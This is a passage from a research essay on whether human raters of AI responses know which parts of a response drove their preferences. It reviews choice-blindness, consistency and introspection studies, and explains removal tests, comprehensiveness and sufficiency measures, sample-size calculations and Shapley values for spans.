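In one comparison, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a response explaining that people had associated the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky, with the Devil. The justification page then showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and cited the remark about brightness.

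That remark came from the response the participant had rejected after having the chance to read it, so it cannot have been a merit of the one they chose. They also called the text accurate, although it confuses Lucifer with a planet and never explains the name. They evidently built this justification from the words on the screen. Their real reason for the original choice is unknown, but it may have been a good one, since the response they chose did answer the question.

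The morning star case is atypical of the undetected swaps. Of the 111 justifications in the table that fitted one response or the other, 62% fitted the original choice, even though the participant was looking at the other text. These participants evidently remembered a feature of the response they had chosen, but that feature may not have caused the choice. The shoppers' explanations may have fitted their stockings too. The sorting of the justifications was also uncertain, since a second review of those assigned to the swapped response led to 13 changes.

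"Undetected" here means only that the participant did not object in writing. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants, and nine people who had not objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu considers the difference between not noticing and not objecting immaterial for training, because the recorded data would be the same. It matters more for attributing preferences, because someone who notices the swap and politely justifies the text on the screen is not mistaken about their own reasons.

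The experiment also does not show that 91% of the original choices were unreliable, because participants made them before the swap. Wu separately flipped labels in the dataset and found that the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. But missing a swap does not flip a label, so developers cannot use the human experiment to estimate how many of their labels are wrong.

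Participants wrote justifications rather than marking spans, and they saw only one response as they wrote. Raters who mark spans usually see both responses, and they may mark before choosing, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, so they have no earlier choice to misremember. The 91% figure therefore doesn't apply to marking. However, Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped preferences for faces carried over into people's later choices, and a similar risk does apply to marking. If the same raters mark a response and then judge a shortened version of it, having explained their first choice could affect the second.

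### Answers with no preference behind them

Asking what caused a preference assumes that the rater had one. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption, drawing on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

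Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' answers on a spectrum according to how much information they give about what the rater values. Non-attitudes give none. Constructed preferences, which people form during the task from whatever stands out, give some. Genuine preferences give the most and tend to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings. Answers can also be artefacts of the task. One rater scored a response that only repeated the prompt at 47 on one occasion and at 1 on another, probably because they had not read it carefully the first time.

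The researchers propose four checks:

| Check | What researchers need | What a failure suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The same item on different occasions | The rater has no preference |
| Wording | Equivalent items in different words | The rater forms the preference on the spot |
| Order | Items in random order | The rater is making little effort |
| Interpretation | Several items about the same quality, plus data about raters | Raters understand the question differently |

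The last check is necessary because a rater can misread the question and still answer it consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give stable answers and mark different spans without disagreeing about the text.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They also report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this is close to true by definition because they identify non-attitudes partly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference.

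The researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is, to check the effect of wording. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Across pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

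When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The gap could arise partly because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, in which case filtering would favour severe raters as well as careful ones. The changed verdicts show that many labels depend on whose ratings a developer keeps, but they don't show that the new labels are better. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

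Raters who mark spans need a way to say they have no particular reason for their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". If an interface requires a mark for every choice, some marks will come from people with nothing to report. But an unstable preference can still have a cause. A rater who dislikes a sentence one time and likes it another could mark it correctly both times.

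### When people do know their reasons

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge than the older experiments suggest. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. A table of nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby, described each option. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists' predictions for homes averaged 0.44.

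About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers saw all the participants' choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, but their correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So by Nisbett and Wilson's test, the participants knew more about their reasons than an outsider could guess.

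Raters of AI responses have a harder task than Morris and colleagues' participants, who saw attributes labelled in a table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Those participants also reported their general priorities over 100 choices, while a rater's mark applies to one response. Someone may know that they value accuracy and still be wrong about which sentence decided a particular comparison. Morris and colleagues asked only about the listed attributes, so their study could not show whether people would recognise an influence such as position.

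People's accuracy about what influenced them also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits measured, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted it. A developer therefore can't find the accurate raters by asking them how well they understand their own judgments.

Self-knowledge looks weaker in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, an experiment on choosing schools. Parents rated how important each attribute of a school was to them, and their ratings correlated on average at 0.39 with weights estimated from their choices. This figure is not directly comparable with those for homes and films, because it compares different parents on the same attribute, while Morris and colleagues compared different attributes for the same person. Replacing the estimated weights with the parents' stated weights changed the predicted choice in 16% of cases.

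Together, the experiments fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report noticeable, plausible influences more accurately than unlikely ones. A rater who chose an egg recipe for its clear timing could probably say so, but one swayed by "Enjoy your breakfast!" might not think of it, because good wishes seem a poor reason to prefer cooking advice.

### A valid criticism and a true cause

Raters can mark errors usefully without knowing what caused their preferences. If a rater marks "Add salt so the water boils faster" as wrong, the criticism is valid whether or not the sentence affected their preference, and a developer can check the claim and correct it. The same goes for a faulty sum, an invented quotation or an ignored instruction.

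The difference between the two uses matters when a developer wants to know what training will reinforce. Suppose raters reliably mark the salt as wrong but mostly choose between responses by their tone. The marks would help an editor correct the text, but training on the choices would still make the model friendlier. Marks of liking are also harder to check than marks of error, because no one can look up whether a closing line is charming.

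Even when raters are asked to mark errors, their marks need checking. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people marked errors in summaries after comparing them with longer source texts. Only 24% passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for passing. When experts examined a sample of the marks, slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that people marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. Such a mark may accurately record what bothered the rater even though the criticism is invalid.

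### Safeguards, and which of them researchers have tested

The safeguard with the best evidence is to plant errors in known places and test whether raters notice and locate them. Kocmi and colleagues, for example, changed one translation to "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Raters marked 76% of the planted errors under the established scheme, which uses error categories, and 56% under Kocmi and colleagues' scheme, but the first group was also more experienced at marking errors.

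Planted errors can also show whether raters rely too heavily on software that marks errors first. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) tested this by leaving the planted errors unmarked. Raters passed 69% of the checks with the software's help and 65% without it, so there was no sign that they had stopped looking for errors themselves. However, random words are easier to spot than a subtly misleading sentence, so a rater who catches planted words may still miss such a sentence.

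These checks test whether raters notice errors. To test whether raters know what influences their choices, a researcher could apply Nisbett and Wilson's method to marking. The researcher would add "Enjoy your breakfast!" to a random half of the responses, then see whether more people choose those responses and whether they mark the line.

The evidence for having raters mark before they choose is weaker. Kocmi and colleagues had raters mark before scoring, which is similar, but did not test the reverse order in an otherwise identical task. Raters may also make up their minds while reading, before they mark anything.

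Reasons that people read before making a judgement can change it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate how plausible an answer to a commonsense question was on a five-point scale. When a language model's argument against the answer appeared beside it, average ratings were 0.94 points lower on one set of questions and 0.76 lower on another. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of correct ones, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it seem doubtful. A rater's own marks may affect their judgement less than someone else's argument would, but they could still affect it.

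Repeating items is a tested way to check raters' choices, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* raters changed many of their choices when they saw an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeats would be informative. But a rater who always favours the response on the right will look consistent if the positions stay the same, so the repeats should also swap the two responses. Recording what raters read, as in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, adds evidence that doesn't depend on self-report.

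Morris and colleagues' comparison with observers would be a useful addition. After a rater had chosen a response and marked the spans that seemed decisive, a second person would see the choice and guess which spans had decided it. If the guesses were as accurate as the rater's marks, the marks would be no evidence that the rater had special insight into the choice. To measure the accuracy of either, researchers would first have to remove or rewrite spans to find out which ones affected the choice.

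## Testing a span by removing or rewriting it

A removal test compares versions of a response that differ in one span. For response A in the egg example, it would work like this:

1. The researchers list the spans to test. The list should include some that nobody marked, because otherwise the test cannot find an influence that raters failed to notice.
2. They write a version of A without each span and leave the rest unchanged.
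3. They randomly assign each rater to the full response or to one of the shortened versions. Every rater compares that text with the same rival, response B, under the same instructions, and the two texts appear in random order.
4. They subtract the share of raters who choose the shortened version from the share who choose the full one.

The result is the leave-one-out effect, such as the fall from 70% to 45% when "Enjoy your breakfast!" is missing.

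Researchers could instead show the full response beside the shortened one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same effect should lead about 74% of raters to prefer the full version. This design needs fewer judgements, but it draws raters' attention to the last line because the two texts differ only there. Someone who had never noticed the good wishes might decide that they are out of place in cooking advice. Comparing each version with B draws less attention to the line, as in the original comparison.

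### Deleting, masking, isolating and rewriting

There are several ways to take a span out. Here they are applied to the sentence about salt:

| Method | What the rater reads | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | "Boil it for six minutes, then put it straight into cold water. Enjoy your breakfast!" | The text is shorter and may no longer read well |
| Masking | The full response with the salt sentence blacked out | The rater can see that something is missing |
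| Keeping only the span | "Add salt so the water boils faster." | The text no longer answers the question |
| Neutral rewriting | The full response with "Use a pan that is big enough." in place of the salt sentence | The new sentence may have an effect of its own |

Deleting a span comes closest to testing what would have happened without it. Its main weakness is that it often damages the text. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*. To test whether a classifier rated online comments as more toxic because they mentioned a particular group, they took 200 harmless comments that referred to Islam and removed the reference in different ways. One method deleted words on a list, another replaced them with Christian equivalents, and a third had a language model rewrite the comment. Three of the researchers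 then rated the results without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Fluent | Usable overall | Average change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 46.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Language-model rewrite | 95.7% | 62.3% | −0.15 |

A usable version had to be fluent, free of references to Islam, still harmless and reasonably close to the original in meaning. Deletion did not always produce one. In one comment, the writer complained that an article had not mentioned three particular words, and deleting those words left a complaint about three pairs of empty quotation marks. But every usable deletion received the top score for similarity of meaning, and no substitution did.

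The method deleted individual words, often from the middle of a sentence, so removing whole sentences from an AI response should damage the grammar less. Substitution worked for 98.5% of the comments in which deletion had worked, which suggests that these were the easy cases. Researchers who discard the versions that read badly will therefore mostly test spans that are easy to remove, such as closing remarks, and will learn less about steps in an argument.

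The choice of method can change the estimated effect. In the last column of the table, the average toxicity score fell twice as far after deletion as after substitution. The usable comments differed between methods, which may explain part of the gap. Fryer and colleagues also suggest that the classifier may score all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, in which case replacing one religion with another would leave much of the effect in place. A rewrite of the salt sentence has the same limitation, because it measures how much more or less raters like the salt than the advice about the pan.

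### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who study how models classify text have standard measures for removal tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human marks, defined two of them:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of marked words, and m is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a film review is positive, 40% without the marked words, and 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. Good marks score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, since a low sufficiency score means the marked words were nearly enough by themselves.

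To apply these measures to preferences, researchers can replace m with v. For a set of spans R, comprehensiveness becomes v(N) − v(N without R), which is the leave-one-out effect when R is a single span. Sufficiency becomes v(N) − v(R), which is less useful because a span can affect a preference without being a useful answer by itself. A response that consisted only of "Enjoy your breakfast!" would almost never beat B, so its sufficiency score would be close to 0.70, the worst possible, even though the line added 25 points to the full response. Sufficiency makes more sense for classifying reviews, where a single word such as "dreadful" can reveal that a review is negative.

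DeYoung and colleagues also removed random words for comparison. On film reviews, they removed the words ranked most important by LIME, a method that scores each word by testing many altered copies of the text. This lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187 across several amounts of removal. Removing random words lowered it by 0.058, nearly a third as much. Without this comparison, some of the drop caused by deleting any words at all would be counted as evidence that the chosen words mattered.

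In the same results, the words that people thought important were not always the ones the model depended on. DeYoung and colleagues also ranked words by the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word. This ranking agreed better with people's marks than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing its top words had less effect (0.129) than removing LIME's.

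Other studies have tested spans on people instead of a model. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) replaced the marked words with asterisks and had two people guess whether the remaining text was positive or negative. If the marks had covered everything informative, the guesses would be right about 50% of the time. The evaluators had to guess before saying whether they had found any real clues, because the researchers expected people to save time by claiming that a text was impossible to judge. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) tested sufficiency by showing people the marked words and asking whether they would be unable, probably able or definitely able to give the right answer. This procedure is quicker, but it records whether people think they could answer, whereas the guessing test checks their answers.

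Both tests, unlike preferences, have a correct answer. A rater who can still tell that a recipe is about eggs may no longer prefer it. Models are also still commonly used as judges. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) measures both properties with a classifier that predicts the outcomes of human rights cases, alongside an evaluation by legal experts.

### Human marks that a model could do without

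Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, deleted the words that people had marked in six datasets to test how much those words mattered. Models made all the judgements. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained for each task. Removing the marked words lowered its confidence by about 0.3 to 0.5, so those words affected its judgements, but the remaining text often contained other evidence.

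One example was a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the person had marked. The model was just as confident when given only the marked attack as when given the whole comment, but removing that attack lowered its confidence by only 0.001 because the other attack remained. Someone who checked only whether the removal changed the model's final judgement would have concluded that the marked attack had no effect.

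Carton and colleagues then looked for redundancy within the marks. They moved a growing random share of the marked words from the marked set to the rest of the text. If the model can still predict the label from the marked words that remain, the moved words are either redundant or irrelevant. To tell which, the researchers checked whether adding the moved words made the rest of the text more informative. It quickly did for film reviews, short film-review excerpts and Wikipedia comments, so the marks there contained several pieces of evidence for the same label. In two other tasks that involved comparing texts, words tended to be informative only in combination. Redundancy can make every leave-one-out effect small even when the spans matter together, so measuring it requires removing more than one span at a time.

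These results also depend on the models used to test the marks. For one pair of sentences, people had marked "sits" and "laying" to show that a man could not be doing both. A person can see the contradiction from those two words, but the model could not detect it, so the marks scored close to zero for sufficiency. In another task, the model classified comments as containing no attack by default, so an empty set of marks looked perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each result with the model's prediction for an empty text.

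A model may also perform poorly because shortened text is unlike its training data. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone, its accuracy on such text improved on four of the six datasets. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) therefore tested human marks with a model trained on both full and shortened texts. Human raters have read plenty of incomplete text, but they react to it in their own ways. Carton and colleagues' results do not show how redundant the same marks would be for people. The second insult is a stronger case, because a human reader would notice it too.

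### Side effects of removal

Deleting a span may change a rater's choice for reasons unrelated to what the span said. Without "Boil it for six minutes", response A begins "then put it straight into cold water". Raters may dislike this version because it has no boiling time, but also because it starts mid-sentence. Other deletions remove the noun that a later "it" or "this method" refers to. Researchers can make small repairs, such as changing the opening to "Put it straight into cold water", and have people who don't know the test's purpose check that each version reads naturally.

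Length is harder to deal with, because every deletion shortens the text. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) gives an example, though it disabled an internal feature of Google's Gemma model rather than deleting text. With this feature, which was linked to recognizing emotions, disabled, the model's answers averaged 66 words, compared with 100 when random features were disabled instead. A GPT-4o judge scored the shorter answers 0.40 points lower on one kind of empathy. Among answers of equal length to the same prompt, the difference shrank to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. On a second kind of empathy, a drop of 0.24 almost disappeared in the same comparison.

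The judge had mostly been rewarding length. A statistical adjustment can reveal this, but *Detection != Reliable Control* cautions that the removal may have changed other things along with length, such as how specific the answers were. For spans, a better remedy is to remove a control span of the same length from the same response. If c is the control span, the effect of span i beyond that of shortening the text is:

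[v(N) − v(N without i)] − [v(N) − v(N without c)] = v(N without c) − v(N without i)

The full response cancels out, so researchers can compare the two shortened versions directly. In the egg example, the cold-water instruction and the sentence about salt are both seven words long. Support for A is 68% without the first and 66% without the second, a difference of 2 points. The good wishes are only three words long, yet removing them lowers support by 25 points, so length cannot explain their effect.

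No control span is completely empty, and removing a useful one would make the tested span look less important. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging the results from several control spans. They should also match the spans' positions where possible, because raters often don't read to the end of a response.

Masking preserves length but leaves a visible gap. Raters may wonder what the researchers hid, or dislike the response because it looks censored. The position of the gaps can also give away information. In one ERASER dataset, people labelled how two sentences were related and marked the words that supported their label. The rules required marks in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but allowed marks only in the second if the pair was neutral. Anyone who knew these rules could narrow down the label from the position of the marks alone. *What to Learn, and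 How* suggests that such leakage probably explains why a model could label these pairs almost perfectly from the marked words.

Raters who have already seen the full response may remember the missing part and mentally fill it in, notice what the researchers are testing, or repeat their earlier choice to appear consistent. Using fresh raters for each version avoids these problems. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, took a similar precaution when people edited pairs of sentences to change how they were related, and had different people check the new labels. No one seems to have directly measured how much remembering a full response affects judgements of a shortened one. With fresh raters, however, the test measures a change across a group and cannot show whose choice changed.

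Rewrites need checking too. *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations* (2026) paired titles that contained causal language with similar titles that did not. For 50 titles, people compared two titles without causal language, one produced by the paper's procedure and one from a baseline group, and chose the one closer in meaning to the original. They chose the procedure's title 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the procedure beat the baseline, but the closer title can still differ from the original in ways that matter. For a preference test, researchers could ask directly whether anything other than the target span has changed. If a language model writes the new version, its style may also affect raters, so some researchers use a method called RATE, which rewrites both versions.

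### Experiments that changed what people saw

Psychologists have used partial displays for decades to find out what people rely on. The best-known method is Bubbles, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns published in 2001. It shows random parts of a picture through small round windows and hides the rest. Over many trials, researchers see which parts help people answer correctly.

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used the method with 45 students and pictures of ten faces. One group identified the person, another judged whether the face was male or female, and a third judged whether it had an expression. The researchers adjusted the number of windows so that people were right 75% of the time. They then scored each region:

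credit = correct answers when the region was visible / all trials when the region was visible

Regions that scored well above 75% had helped. In fine detail, people used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a person, mainly one eye to judge sex, and the mouth to judge expression. They had all seen the same faces, so the difference came from the question they were asked. A span's value similarly depends on what raters are told to judge.

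To use Bubbles on AI responses, researchers could show random sets of sentences and calculate how often raters choose the response when each sentence is present. But Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, found that showing people fragments can change the strategy they use. Three observers judged whether a square pattern marked out by four notched circles was fat or thin. In one version of the task, people who saw the whole pattern in earlier experiments used only one circle, but the observers who saw fragments used two or three, presumably because they had to rely on whatever was visible. A rater who sees only the advice about salt may likewise give it more weight than they would in the full response.

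Murray and Gold proposed varying the contrast slightly across the picture so that all of it stayed visible. The closest equivalent for text is to delete or rewrite one span and leave the rest of the response intact. Their proposal is a good reason to prefer these leave-one-out tests to tests that keep only the span.

Bubbles also needs a lot of data. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, collected about 36,000 trials for 40 images, or 900 per image. People recognized 93% of objects with the background removed, but they often found different images difficult than before. Images built from Bubbles results gave lower accuracy (83%) but matched the original pattern of difficulty better, with a consistency of 0.56 compared with 0.38. So even if people can recognize an object from part of an image, they may not normally use that part.

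People can also make the change themselves. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two editors and asked them to reverse its opinion, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One editor turned a "worst ever" scene into the "wildest ever" and raised the film's rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm or a dismissive adjective. Editing a review took about five minutes in pilot tests.

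The researchers hoped the edits would show which parts of a review determined its label. But the two editors' changes overlapped by only 25.5%, and the overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse an opinion, so one successful edit doesn't identify a unique cause. The same would be true if a rater edited response A until they no longer preferred it.

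Some experiments on AI text come closer to a removal test. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) varied a chatbot's apology while keeping its correction of the mistake the same. The chatbot either simply said sorry, explained the cause of the error, or acknowledged the inconvenience. The researchers wrote every version in full, so no text had gaps. This method works well when a response has clearly separate parts, but many responses do not.

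Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer the words that language models overuse. They first compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training that included human preferences. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Then they had the trained model write many versions of scientific abstracts from the same keywords, and selected 30 pairs in which the two abstracts were nearly equal in length but one contained far more of the overused words.

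The researchers recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, they kept 4,039 ratings from 213 people. Participants chose the abstract with more of the tested words 52.4% of the time. When that abstract contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word stood out.

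The evidence for an overall preference is weaker than the headline test suggests. That test gives a significant result, but it treats the ratings as independent, although each person gave about 19. Juzek and Ward also report a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its average of 0.524 is highly significant when compared with zero, but no preference would give 0.5. The average is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5 (the regression's standard error is about 0.016), which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The preference also varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 8 points, more than three times the average effect.

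The model wrote each abstract separately, so the abstracts differed in more than the overused words. Juzek and Ward found no obvious pattern in the other differences, but acknowledged that sentence structure or style could have influenced people. A removal test would start with one abstract and replace only the overused words.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite individual AI responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, whereas language models judging the pairs chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A removal test that used those models as judges would badly overestimate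 how much flattery appeals to people.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error around a 50% result is about 10 points either way, so people could still modestly like or dislike flattery. The changes also affected the whole response, and raters compared the two versions with each other rather than with a competing response. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore measured a feature's average appeal, which may differ from the effect of any one span. No published study appears to systematically remove parts of AI assistants' responses and ask people to judge the responses again.

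### How many judgements a test needs

Such a study would need many raters. To compare two versions of a response against the same rival, the approximate number of judgements for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of raters who choose each version over the rival. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. A similar formula applies when raters compare two versions directly and we test whether their preference differs from 50%.

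| Test | Difference to detect | Judgements needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two versions against a rival | 70% to 45% | about 58 per version |
| Two versions against a rival | 70% to 55% | about 160 per version |
| Two versions against a rival | 70% to 66% | about 2,100 per version |
| Two versions against a rival | 70% to 68% | about 8,400 per version |
| Direct comparison | 60% against 50% | about 194 in total |
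| Direct comparison | 52.4% against 50% | about 3,400 in total |

Testing the good wishes in the egg example would take about 116 judgements across the two versions, which is feasible, but testing the cold water would take nearly 17,000. In practice, removal tests on a single response can find large effects but cannot show that a span has no effect.

A direct comparison needs far fewer judgements. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, about 32 would be enough to detect the effect of the good wishes. Researchers could use direct comparisons to screen many spans, then test the most promising ones against the original rival, where raters are less likely to notice what has changed.

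These figures assume that each judgement comes from a different person and that researchers test only one span. If they test ten spans that have no effect, and the tests are independent, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. Lowering the significance level to 0.5% for each test corrects for this, but detecting a fall from 70% to 55% then needs about 270 judgements per version instead of about 160. Testing ten shortened versions against the full response would therefore take almost 3,000 judgements about one answer.

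No experiment on AI text described here came close to that for a single response. Juzek and Ward had about 135 ratings per pair, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had three. Both studies spread their ratings over many texts, which is a sensible way to study a kind of word or style but gives little information about any particular passage.

### What one rater's choice can show

A developer with only one rater and one shortened response can't be sure that the removed words decided the rater's original choice. For example, a rater might first choose A, then choose B when "Enjoy your breakfast!" is missing, even if the good wishes didn't decide the first choice.

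But the rater might have switched even without the deletion. Suppose this rater has a 70% chance of choosing A each time. If the deletion makes no difference, there is still a 30% chance of choosing B the second time. Similarly, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their choices after three days, with no change to the text. If the deletion lowers the rater's chance of choosing A to 45%, the chance of a switch is 55%. A switch is therefore only about 1.8 times as likely if the line matters as if it doesn't. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be about 65% confident that the line matters.

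The evidence is much stronger when the rater is consistent. If they would choose the full response over B 95% of the time and the shortened one 45% of the time, a switch is 11 times as likely as if the deletion did nothing. A single removal is therefore most informative when the rater considered A much better than B and has given the same answer before. Even then, the rater may have reacted to an awkward gap or remembered the full response.

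Even a reliable switch in preference would apply only to this line, in this response, against this rival. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a message in similar contexts, its average effect across contexts, and the effect of a general feature such as incivility. Removing the good wishes from one answer about eggs does not show whether friendly closings help in other answers. Researchers would have to remove such lines from many responses to find out, and the average effect might not describe the rater who made the original choice.

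## When the effect of one span depends on another

A removal test measures what a span contributes while the rest of the response stays in place. If the rest changes, the same span may contribute more, less or nothing, which statisticians call an interaction.

### How spans interact

Suppose an answer to the egg question begins "Boil it for six minutes" and ends "So six minutes is all it needs". The last sentence is redundant, like the second insult in the Wikipedia comment. Deleting either sentence has little effect, but deleting both ruins the response.

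By contrast, a caveat such as "Add a minute if the egg is very large" is useful only if the response also gives a boiling time. Single words depend on each other even more. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress" in *SPEX*, which presents a method for finding interactions in a language model's input. Methods that give each word one score assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although neither word is praise. Similarly, *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) points out that "not" has no sentiment of its own in "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". Dividing a response into sentences instead of words keeps most of these pairs together.

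Removal tests can give a correct sentence a negative effect when another sentence contradicts it. If a response says to boil the egg for six minutes and later says that four is the maximum, raters may dislike the contradiction and prefer a version with only one of the two figures. Deleting either sentence then improves the response, so both get a negative effect.

One serious error can outweigh everything else in a response. Suppose the response also suggests reheating the boiled egg in its shell in the microwave, which can make it explode. A rater who notices this will probably reject the response even if the timing is clear. Every other span will seem unimportant until someone removes the dangerous advice.

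The other span may even be in the rival response. An exact boiling time in A counts for more if B says "a few minutes" than if B gives the same time. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this, because it gives A the same score whatever A is compared with. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) found a similar effect when people rated texts containing errors. Seeing visual context made errors about colour and type seem more severe, but not the other errors. A rival response that gives the correct figure could likewise expose a wrong one. Researchers can check for this by testing the same deletion from A against two versions of B.

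### A worked example with three spans

Take a response made up of an answer (a), a repetition of it (b) and a caveat (c):

- a: "Boil it for six minutes."
- b: "Six minutes is all it needs."
- c: "Add a minute if the egg is very large."

There are eight versions, counting the blank one. The average ratings below are invented, on a scale where a blank response scores 0.

| Spans kept | v |
| --- | --- |
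| none | 0 |
| a | 6 |
| b | 6 |
| c | −1 |
| a and b | 6 |
| a and c | 8 |
| b and c | 8 |
| a, b and c | 8 |

The leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N without i), is 8 − 8 = 0 for a, 0 for b, and 8 − 6 = 2 for c. Each figure correctly gives the drop in rating when that span alone is deleted. But deleting a and b together lowers the rating from 8 to −1, so the two zeros don't mean that both spans are dispensable.

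Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share the proceeds of cooperation, take the other versions into account. In the form given by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such measures, the Shapley value of span i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of spans that does not include i, |S| is the number of spans in S, and n is the total number of spans. If the researcher adds spans to a blank response one at a time, the fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the spans in S come before i. Each span keeps its position in the text whatever the order.

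With three spans there are six orders, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

| Order of adding | a adds | b adds | c adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| a, c, b | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

Whichever copy of the answer comes first gets the credit, so over all the orders a and b share it equally. Every row adds up to 8, and so do the averages.

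To measure an interaction directly, researchers compare what two spans add together with what they add separately. For spans i and j, added to a set T that contains neither:

Δ(i, j; T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

For a and b this is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 without the caveat and 8 − 8 − 8 + (−1) = −9 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages these differences over the possible sets T:

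I(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(i, j; T)

With three spans, both weights are one half, so the index for a and b is −7.5. It is negative because a and b together add less than the sum of their separate effects. For a and c, the difference is 3 without b and 0 with it, because b already contains an answer for the caveat to qualify. The index is therefore 1.5, as it is for b and c.

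These figures suit different questions:

| Question | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
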